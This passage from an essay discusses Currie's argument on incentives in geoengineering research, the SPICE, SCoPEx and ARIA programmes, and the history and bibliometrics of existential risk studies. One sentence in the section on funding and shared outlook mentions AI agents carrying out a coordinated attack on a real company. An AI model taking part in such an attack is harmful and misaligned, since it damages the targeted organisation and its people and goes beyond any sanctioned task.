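2. The ability to deploy it would lead to smaller cuts in carbon emissions.
3. So research would lead to smaller cuts in carbon emissions.

Philosophers and economists call this problem *moral hazard*, in which protection against a danger can make people less careful to avoid it. A parallel argument is that the ability to deploy the technology might be disastrous without reliable international institutions. If countries used particles to offset a lot of warming and then suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise much faster than they otherwise would have.

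Currie takes both arguments seriously but doesn't think they settle the matter. The social changes needed for rapid emission cuts may also have bad consequences, and geoengineering might be worth having even if it weakened those cuts somewhat. He also cites Albert Lin, who found good evidence in other areas that people take more risks when they feel protected. This makes the second premise more believable, but doesn't show how much less governments would do about emissions.

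The second tension is between keeping science productive and holding dangerous research accountable. Scientists compete for credit, which encourages them to work quickly, publish often, and choose subjects where they expect to succeed. Consultation and oversight slow them down and make success less certain. A society that wants the research done responsibly may therefore impose conditions under which few good scientists will do it.

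### New names and reassuring statements

One response to the first tension is to stop calling the research geoengineering. In 2015, a committee of the US National Research Council preferred "climate intervention", on the grounds that "engineering" implies precise control. Currie agrees that putting mirrors in space and spreading crushed rock on farmland have little in common, so there are good scientific reasons to drop the broad term. But a new name also helps scientists escape a bad reputation.

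Currie thinks that whether it is acceptable to give the research a new name depends on whether its bad reputation is deserved. If the public greatly overestimates the danger, the new name may be slightly underhanded but fairly harmless. If the public is right, the new name helps dangerous research go ahead. Scientists can judge whether a small release of particles is safe, but they have no special knowledge of how governments will behave once the technology exists, so they can't tell whether the public is right.

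Another response is what Currie calls *decoupling*, in which scientists insist that geoengineering is no substitute for cutting emissions, or that they can study it without helping anyone to deploy it. Currie agrees that geoengineering should not replace emission cuts. But he argues that Navarro's premise is a prediction about what governments will do, so scientists can't refute it by saying what governments ought to do.

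For the same reason, he doubts that stage-gates can solve the first tension. They control what researchers do, but the feared harm would come from governments and companies using the research as an excuse. Stage-gates might still be useful where the outcome depends on how the research proceeds.

### What Currie recommends

Currie recommends that whoever adds a burden to the research also compensate the scientists, for example with new forms of credit. He doesn't ask for fewer rules. He also wants governments to tie the research to funding for emission cuts and to progress on international agreements, and to listen to scientists when making those agreements. He leaves the details of these proposals to others.

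These recommendations may conflict. Suppose a government allowed outdoor tests only in years when it met its emission targets. This might reassure Navarro, but a scientist could then lose her experiment because of a decision about power stations. The subject would become even riskier to work on, so she would need still more compensation.

A reviewer of the paper suggested training scientists to think about the social and political effects of their work. Currie likes this in principle, but thinks training all scientists this way would be excessive, since few do research with such large effects. Requiring it only in controversial fields would make those fields less attractive. He prefers to create specialist roles for people who can connect the science with its politics, so that researchers don't each have to master both.

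### Harvard tries again

At the end of the paper, Currie mentions that a Harvard group had announced a similar project in March 2017, with a balloon launch planned for early 2018, and wonders whether it will do better. The project, SCoPEx (the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment), did no better. The team wanted to test its equipment before the scientific experiment because, as the Keutsch Group explains, only a few balloons with propellers had ever flown in the stratosphere. SCoPEx had an independent advisory committee, and in 2021 the researchers halted a planned launch in Sweden on its recommendation, according to MIT Climate's *Geoengineering researchers have halted plans for a balloon launch in Sweden* (2021). By 2024 Harvard had abandoned the experiment.

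A second failure makes it less likely that SPICE was just unlucky with its patent, but people can draw opposite lessons from it. Currie's argument suggests that oversight made a modest test too difficult. The Verge's *A controversial experiment to artificially cool Earth was canceled* presents it as an example of what happens when researchers don't consult communities. SPICE can be read the same way, since its advisers thought the team should have talked to environmental groups before announcing the test. Early consultation takes time, but it may protect a scientist's career if it prevents a public row. Two cancelled projects can't settle which lesson is right, because neither shows what happens when scientists consult people thoroughly from the start.

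### Britain's new programme

A better test is now under way at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government created to fund unusually risky research. ARIA has a £56.8 million programme on what it calls "climate cooling", about 35 times SPICE's budget, ignoring inflation. It announced most of the grants in spring 2025, ranging from £140,000 to £9.9 million, according to Spencer Jones (2025), in *UK invests £45.5m in climate cooling research*. SRM360 reports that ARIA became the world's largest single funder of solar geoengineering research.

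The money shows that SPICE's cancellation didn't permanently deter funders. Watson stayed in the field too, and now leads an ARIA-funded team in Bristol that is developing drones to study particles from volcanic eruptions (Symes 2026, *Exploring Climate Cooling*). Perhaps the stigma faded, or continued warming made the subject seem too important to neglect. Either way, the incentives changed a good deal without any general reform of scientific careers.

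Outdoor research has recovered much less. Five of the 22 projects include outdoor experiments. By April 2026, one team was pumping seawater onto Arctic ice in northern Canada to thicken it, and another was continuing earlier research on cloud brightening at the Great Barrier Reef. The other three were still looking for sites, and ARIA had not confirmed any location in Britain. Each team must consult local people, who can ask for changes, and publish an independent environmental and legal assessment. An oversight committee then examines the plan, and ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision. OKdiario's *The sky could become a climate shield* reports that outdoor tests of seawater spray won't begin before 2028, at least sixteen years after SPICE gave up its own outdoor test.

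The programme follows part of Currie's advice. ARIA's *Community engagement* says that teams get a dedicated budget and expert help for consultation, so they needn't spend their research money on it. This support covers the cost of consultation but doesn't give a young scientist any credit for doing it. If the remaining experiments go ahead, they will be evidence that strict oversight and controversial research can coexist when a funder pays for both. Currie's worry will look stronger if the experiments fall through after years of preparation.

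### Private money and public refusal

Currie limits his argument to universities because companies have different incentives and may need different rules. This limitation has become serious, because ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* warns that companies backed by venture capital now work on climate cooling "outside of any governance framework". Their employees need investors and customers more than academic credit, so rules that apply only to publicly funded scientists might leave more of the research to people under less supervision. This would strengthen Currie's case for considering the side effects of governance, but the companies may have entered the field to make money, not because university scientists had stayed away.

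ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) adds new evidence about decoupling. It describes three two-day simulations in which 35 academics, policy experts and others played governments and other parties in a crisis over stratospheric particles. None of the three groups agreed on how to govern the technology. Some players exploited the unclear line between research and deployment to protect their own countries' experiments, which supports Currie's view that researchers can't separate the two just by declaring them separate. Other players often ignored those representing scientists, which suggests that getting governments to listen to scientists will be difficult. The players weren't real governments, though, and ARIA has an interest in concluding that the world needs more independent research.

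Opponents want governments to stop funding the research. Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which makes this demand, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The article is about a summit in Reykjavik in October 2026 that drew more than 250 people, so the field has grown despite the agreement. Other critics doubt the scientific case. McLaren (2021) argues in *Clash of Geofutures and the Remaking of Planetary Order* that assessments of geoengineering usually underplay the social and political difficulties, and that the models tend to assume an idealised kind of global control. The failed negotiations in ARIA's simulations give this criticism some support.

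Someone who signed the agreement wants ambitious young scientists to avoid solar geoengineering. If incentives discourage them from working on it, then by Currie's definition the science is well-adapted to her goals and badly adapted to Watson's. More information about careers and funding wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

Agreement about the ultimate goal would not necessarily settle whether to encourage geoengineering research. John Halstead, whose paper appeared in the same special issue of *Futures* as Currie's, considered whether such research would raise or lower existential risk. As Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Halstead draws on the philosopher Hilary Greaves's idea of "complex cluelessness", in which there are plausible arguments on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A funder who cared only about preventing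 extinction could therefore have to decide whether to encourage the research before knowing whether it makes extinction more likely.

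## How existential risk research has developed since

Currie's geoengineering paper appeared in a special issue of *Futures* on the future of research into catastrophic and existential risk. Many of the issue's papers began as talks at the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, which CSER organised. In their introduction, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe a young, fast-growing field. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had done much of the early work. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute followed in 2011, CSER and the Global Challenges Foundation in 2012, and groups in Kyoto, Boston and Freiburg by 2016. Four universities, including Copenhagen and Harvard, had started courses or workshops that covered existential risk. Governments had also taken a few early steps. The British chief scientific adviser's annual report for 2014 had a chapter on the subject, and Finland's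 government later sponsored a full report on it.

In this introduction, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh use Bostrom's definition of existential risk, although Currie's paper of the same year uses a much broader one. Using both is consistent with Currie's view that different definitions suit different contexts, but it could confuse people who read the two together.

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought researchers had paid too much attention to "knock-out" events, such as an asteroid impact or a pandemic, and too little to slow collapses and chains of smaller failures. They pointed out that even apparent knock-outs may depend on earlier damage. For example, research on the end-Cretaceous extinction suggests that North America's land animals and plants had become more vulnerable before the disaster. They wanted people from many disciplines, and from outside universities, to study such processes, and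 they wanted more democratic discussion of how societies develop technology. Three contributors to the issue had already helped to start an all-party group on future generations in the British Parliament in January 2018.

### Boring apocalypses and failing systems

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Liu, Lauta and Maas argue that it is unhelpful to focus on explosions and plagues that could kill everybody at once, because the world might also collapse slowly, through problems that look unremarkable one at a time. They borrow a distinction from the study of ordinary disasters between *hazard* (the harmful event), *exposure* (who and what lies in its path) and *vulnerability* (how badly they would suffer). If the same drought hits two countries, one with two years of grain in store and one with two weeks, only the second starves. Similarly, a wheat disease might destroy a world that grew little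 besides wheat, but would only be a nuisance if the world grew many crops.

Liu and colleagues add many subjects to the field, because anything that makes a society fragile could matter. This broader scope is a strength if the neglected dangers are real, but it also makes it harder to say what the field should leave out. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh admit that setting strict limits may be difficult.

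Shahar Avin led a group that offered a way to organise this larger territory. Its members were a philosopher of science, an ecologist, a disaster lawyer, a computational geneticist, a conservation biologist and a cosmologist. They noted that researchers usually started from one event, such as a nuclear war, and traced its effects. Their own scheme has three parts, which Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, describe in detail:

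| Part of a catastrophe | Kinds | Example: a huge eruption |
|---|---|---|
| A critical system fails | Seven levels, from physical conditions through cells and organisms to ecosystems and society | Harvests fail because the sky is dark |
| The harm spreads worldwide | Natural processes, human-made networks, and things that copy themselves, such as viruses | Dust travels through the upper air |
| People fail to prevent or limit it | Individuals, relations between people, institutions, and coordination beyond institutions | Governments hold too little food and ban exports |

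According to the second part of the scheme, a regional famine need not threaten humanity because most famines have no way to spread. The scheme also shows that an eruption, an asteroid and the burning cities of a nuclear war could all ruin harvests by filling the air with debris and blocking the sun. A country that learned to produce food without much sunlight would be better prepared for all three, even if nobody could say which was most likely.

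If a scenario takes one kind from each part, there are 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 combinations, and a team could work through them in order. Currie's own paper recommends this sort of systematic search for dangers. But the classification can't reveal a danger that fits none of its categories, and it doesn't show which combinations are worth studying at length. Another paper in the special issue assessed ways to prevent or weaken a supervolcanic eruption, many of them ambitious and untested. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh praise it for "systematic creativity".

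Research on whole systems has continued. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard, Ó hÉigeartaigh and nine others, 2025) sets out a framework for how features of the global system add to the risk of catastrophe. This partly answers the 2018 appeal, though more work is needed to estimate how likely a slow collapse is.

### What the publications show

*The state of global catastrophic risk research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence about the field's range. In July 2024 they searched the open database OpenAlex for documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437. They grouped these by *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same sources. A source counts for less the more documents cite it. If 500 documents in the set cite a book, it adds 1/500 to the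 link between any two of them, whereas if only two cite it, it adds 1/2.

After removing irrelevant material, Jehn and colleagues were left with 1,105 documents in ten clusters: artificial intelligence, climate change, pandemics, governance, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, biotechnology, and the field's founding texts. Output grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Founding texts and governance dominated in the 2000s. Research has since spread more evenly across the clusters, and the food security cluster appeared in 2015.

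In 2020 the number of documents fell, although total scientific output did not. Only the pandemic cluster grew. Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers dropped other subjects to work on Covid. If so, people in this field can change direction quickly when they see a reason to, unlike the cautious scientists Currie describes. The shift could equally mean that they all tend to move in the same direction.

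About a quarter of each year's publications are on AI, with climate change close behind, but there is no cluster on nuclear war, asteroids or ecosystem collapse. Jehn and colleagues find the absence of ecosystem collapse especially surprising. Their search method partly explains these gaps. Nuclear war has had its own researchers since 1945, and a study of nuclear winter need never use the phrase "existential risk". Newer worries such as AI had no established literature, so research on them is more likely to use the phrase.

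Priorities also differ between organisations. According to the World Academy of Art and Science, a December 2025 report by the Global Challenges Foundation, one of the bodies on the 2018 list, covers climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, and asteroids. Three of these five subjects match or overlap with gaps in the academic literature.

The range of authors is much narrower than the range of topics. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute around 60% of the publications, and very few come from outside the richer countries. About 75% of authors are men, judging by first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. In the clusters on food security and founding texts, a small group writes most of the documents. Many of the most prolific authors have worked at four organisations: CSER, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute,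 the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), and FHI, which has since closed. The data end too early to show the effect of FHI's closure.

These results don't directly measure creativity in Currie's sense, because bibliographic coupling is based on what papers cite, not which methods they use. Jehn and colleagues also belong to the field they measured. Several work at ALLFED or CSER, and the team decided by majority vote which clusters were relevant. Roughly half of the documents had no real connection to the main group, which could reflect great variety, researchers who don't read one another, or faulty reference lists in the database.

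### Where the shared outlook came from

Beard and Torres tell the history behind these numbers up to 2020. They divide it into three waves, which overlap and involve many of the same people.

The first wave began in the early 2000s among *transhumanists*, who hope that technology will let people outgrow their biological limits. They thought the worst thing about extinction was the loss of a vast and splendid future. They usually studied one cause of disaster at a time, and they liked bold arguments based on very little data, such as the *doomsday argument*. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far and you are a random pick from everyone who will ever live. Your chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 if the final total is 200 billion, but only 1 in 1,000 if it is 100 trillion. Your place in history is therefore 500 times more likely with the smaller total, which suggests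 that humanity has less time left than people assume. According to Beard and Torres, such arguments are widely accepted inside the field but mostly doubted outside it.

The second wave came with *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members became *longtermists*, who put great weight on the far future because most people who will ever live may not have been born yet. They favoured problems that were important, solvable and neglected, which led many of them to AI and engineered diseases. Their money kept existing centres going and helped found new ones, including CSER. Beard and Torres estimate that, when they wrote, a large share of the field's scholars, and maybe a significant majority, were longtermist effective altruists.

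The third wave is more interested in fragile systems and has no agreed ethical theory. Liu and Avin's papers are typical of it. Beard and Torres place Currie in this wave too, and quote his definition of existential risk as an example of the looser way people had begun to use the term.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) give a much sharper account of the early outlook, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". They say it combines transhumanism, a form of utilitarianism that tries to maximise total well-being, and a strong version of longtermism. They think these beliefs shape even the definition of existential risk. As they read Bostrom's definition, if humanity lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years without much new technology, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

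Few people hold this combination of views. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 members of a transhumanist association who answered a 2007 survey, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may still be correct, but they think it's risky to let one small group's values guide research on which everyone's survival may depend, particularly when the group works at a few elite universities and depends on very rich donors. They would separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the question of why extinction would be bad, and give ordinary people more say over which risks are worth taking.

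### Too cautious, too uniform or too lax

By 2022 members of the field were openly debating what kind of field it was. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* (2022) describes it as at a crossroads, and asks how it should define itself as a community, as a science and as a project for change. There are at least three views of what is wrong with the field, and they call for different remedies.

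Currie's account implies that the field will be narrow, because journals, departments and grant panels reward work near the core of a discipline. Some evidence supports this. Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer who also does research in philosophy and public policy, distinguishes "sexy" risks from "unsexy" ones. Sexy risks are sudden, involve new technology and clearly belong to a discipline. Unsexy risks, such as soil erosion and overfishing, build up slowly and need several disciplines at once. Beard and Torres report that she thinks unsexy risks fit poorly with the way research centres organise and fund their work. Jehn and colleagues add that no journal covers the whole field, so there is no obvious place to publish work that crosses disciplines.

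The field took up many new topics after 2010 without any general reform of scientific careers. If ordinary incentives were strong enough to keep it narrow, the growth of research on food after a catastrophe would be surprising. However, much of that research comes from ALLFED, which is not a university, so its staff may not face the usual pressures. If new topics tend to start outside universities, that supports Currie's diagnosis. Comparing the topics and methods of independent institutes with those of university departments could test this, but OpenAlex mainly records university affiliations, so somebody would have to collect the information by hand.

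The second diagnosis is that funding and a shared outlook have narrowed the field. A donor who favours speculative research can still narrow a field by funding many people to pursue the same idea. Even if they are all hot searchers in Currie's sense, they will leap in the same direction if they start from the same beliefs. Beard and Torres say that effective altruism greatly enlarged the field but also constrained it, because the movement's ideas about value are not widely shared. They also suggest that researchers may have withheld criticism for fear of losing funding.

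Effective altruists can reasonably argue that they chose AI because few others were working on it, and that almost any ethical theory condemns letting humanity die out. Cremer and Kemp answer that people who agree about extinction may still disagree about what to do, for instance about how much the present generation should sacrifice for later ones. AI's share of attention has also become easier to defend. One paper in the 2018 special issue called speculation about general AI "somewhat premature" and a distraction from simpler systems. That judgement looks worse now that AI agents have carried out a coordinated attack on a real company. But it doesn't follow that ecosystems deserve as little attention as they get.

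The funders also did not prevent all dissent. When Cremer and Kemp posted their paper in December 2021, Cremer was affiliated with FHI and Kemp with CSER, the sort of institutions they were criticising. This shows that insiders could publish a harsh critique, but not how many others decided against it. Kemp is also one of Jehn's co-authors, so the review and the critique are not independent evidence. Both mostly establish who is in the field and what they believe, and neither shows which subjects researchers would have chosen if the money had come from elsewhere.

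A third diagnosis is that the field has plenty of ideas but checks them badly. The doomsday argument is bold, but researchers kept using arguments of this type while most outsiders remained unpersuaded. Probability estimates have caused similar problems. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, reviewed the ways of estimating the probability of a catastrophe and made four suggestions for better practice. A later survey, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, opens with Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence than other claims. According to Jehn and colleagues' summary of the findings, some methods are clearly better than others, and the field often relies on the flawed ones.

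Calculations about what to fund can be just as fragile. In a 2023 paper, the philosopher David Thorstad examined the cost-effectiveness of preventing existential risks. According to Jehn and colleagues, he concluded that the answer depends strongly on one's assumptions, although prevention is probably worth the money while humanity spends so little on it. For example, a project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average if only the 8 billion people now alive count. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people, which supposes that humanity never leaves Earth. If those people count too, the same project saves 10 billion lives on average, which makes it more than a million times as valuable without any new fact about the danger.

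Thorstad's conclusion is a criticism of loose reasoning, and it gives no support to the idea that the research is worthless.

Much of the work on AI never reaches a journal at all. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 attempt to collect research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, which found only a small fraction in traditional academic outlets. The rest appeared on sites such as the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Authors there can publish a strange idea within a day, and they don't have to satisfy a referee from another discipline. This is close to the freedom that Currie wants. It also means that an economist or ecologist who could have found the mistake may never see the post. (Readers of such forums do criticise one another, often at length, so publishing there is not the same as having no review.)

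Currie could object that more peer review would make matters worse, given the evidence that reviewers mark down unfamiliar work. He would have a point if the remedy were to send everything to the leading journals. Physicists and historians would also apply different standards to a paper on the collapse of civilisation, and it isn't obvious which would be right. Claire Craig, who wrote about government advice in the 2018 special issue, describes a related conflict between politicians, who fear having failed to act when they should have, and scientists, who fear reporting something that turns out not to be solid. Meeting the scientists' standard of proof may take too long for the politicians.

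Existential risk research can be checked without asking researchers for safer ideas. The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* says that CSER specialises in *structured expert elicitation*, in which researchers consult experts where data are lacking and use procedures to control for the experts' biases. This is the university's own publicity, and the procedures can't supply knowledge that none of the experts has, but they do make it possible to see where a number came from. Jehn and colleagues recommend regular assessments of the whole literature, like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and open reviews of preprints. They also suggest a dedicated journal, but worry that the field may be too small for one and might do better to publish in existing journals.

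The evidence for poor checking seems the most direct of the three, because it concerns the quality of methods that researchers use. The evidence for a shared outlook describes the founders well but is weaker as an explanation of today's gaps. Currie's explanation is plausible but almost untested in this field. People who share a worldview are bad at noticing one another's mistakes and at thinking of alternatives, so recruiting critics from other disciplines could help with both problems. Some of this is already happening. *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023) has co-authors from outside academia, including a member of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, as well as several independent researchers. Sundaram and Mani, both CSER researchers, thank staff at the United Nations disaster office and the International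 Science Council for their support in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### Who has used Currie's ideas

Currie's paper on creativity is now part of the field's standard reading. In September 2024 Open Book Publishers reprinted it as the fifth chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which is edited by SJ Beard and Tom Hobson and free to read. It follows the chapters by Cremer and Kemp and by Liu and colleagues, so readers meet the complaint about shared values before the one about scientific incentives.

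Currie's paper has been reprinted, but Jehn and colleagues give it a single sentence in their review, in a short passage on forecasting and collective intelligence. They summarise it as a call for more exploration, because caution works only when one has a rough idea of the solution. They leave out the part about incentives, although many of their own recommendations, such as new journals and funding for researchers in other countries, are about incentives. Nothing in their review suggests that a funder or university has changed its rules because of Currie's argument.

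One AI alignment researcher has used methodological omnivory, an idea from Currie's work on fossils and ruins, to work out when a field should pursue several lines of research at once. The researcher uses an example from Currie's book, in which people in the fifth-century Maya city of Tikal threw two men into a burning pit. Archaeologists reconstructed the event by combining the bones, chemical traces of where the men came from, missionaries' reports, oral stories, buildings and images, because no single source would have been enough.

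The alignment researcher pictures evidence as objects scattered through a large space. If the objects are spread thinly, as in Tikal, it is better to collect them with many tools. If they are concentrated in one place, a specialist with one good tool does better, as Einstein did. This closely resembles what happened to omnivores and obligates in Currie and Avin's simulation, but it is only an analogy, and nobody has measured how the evidence about AI is distributed.

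The same researcher separates this kind of variety from two others. A field can try several approaches to one precisely stated problem, or it can state the problem in several ways, as nineteenth-century chemists did when they couldn't tell whether water was HO or H₂O. Some relied on weights, others on the volumes of gases or on what electricity could separate, and by the 1860s they had combined enough of these systems to agree. But the researcher is wary of letting a field spread across different problems, because people who can choose drift towards the easier ones, and in alignment somebody has to solve the hard one. Palaeontologists can follow whatever turns out to be interesting, but a field that exists to prevent a particular disaster could become more varied without working on how to prevent it.
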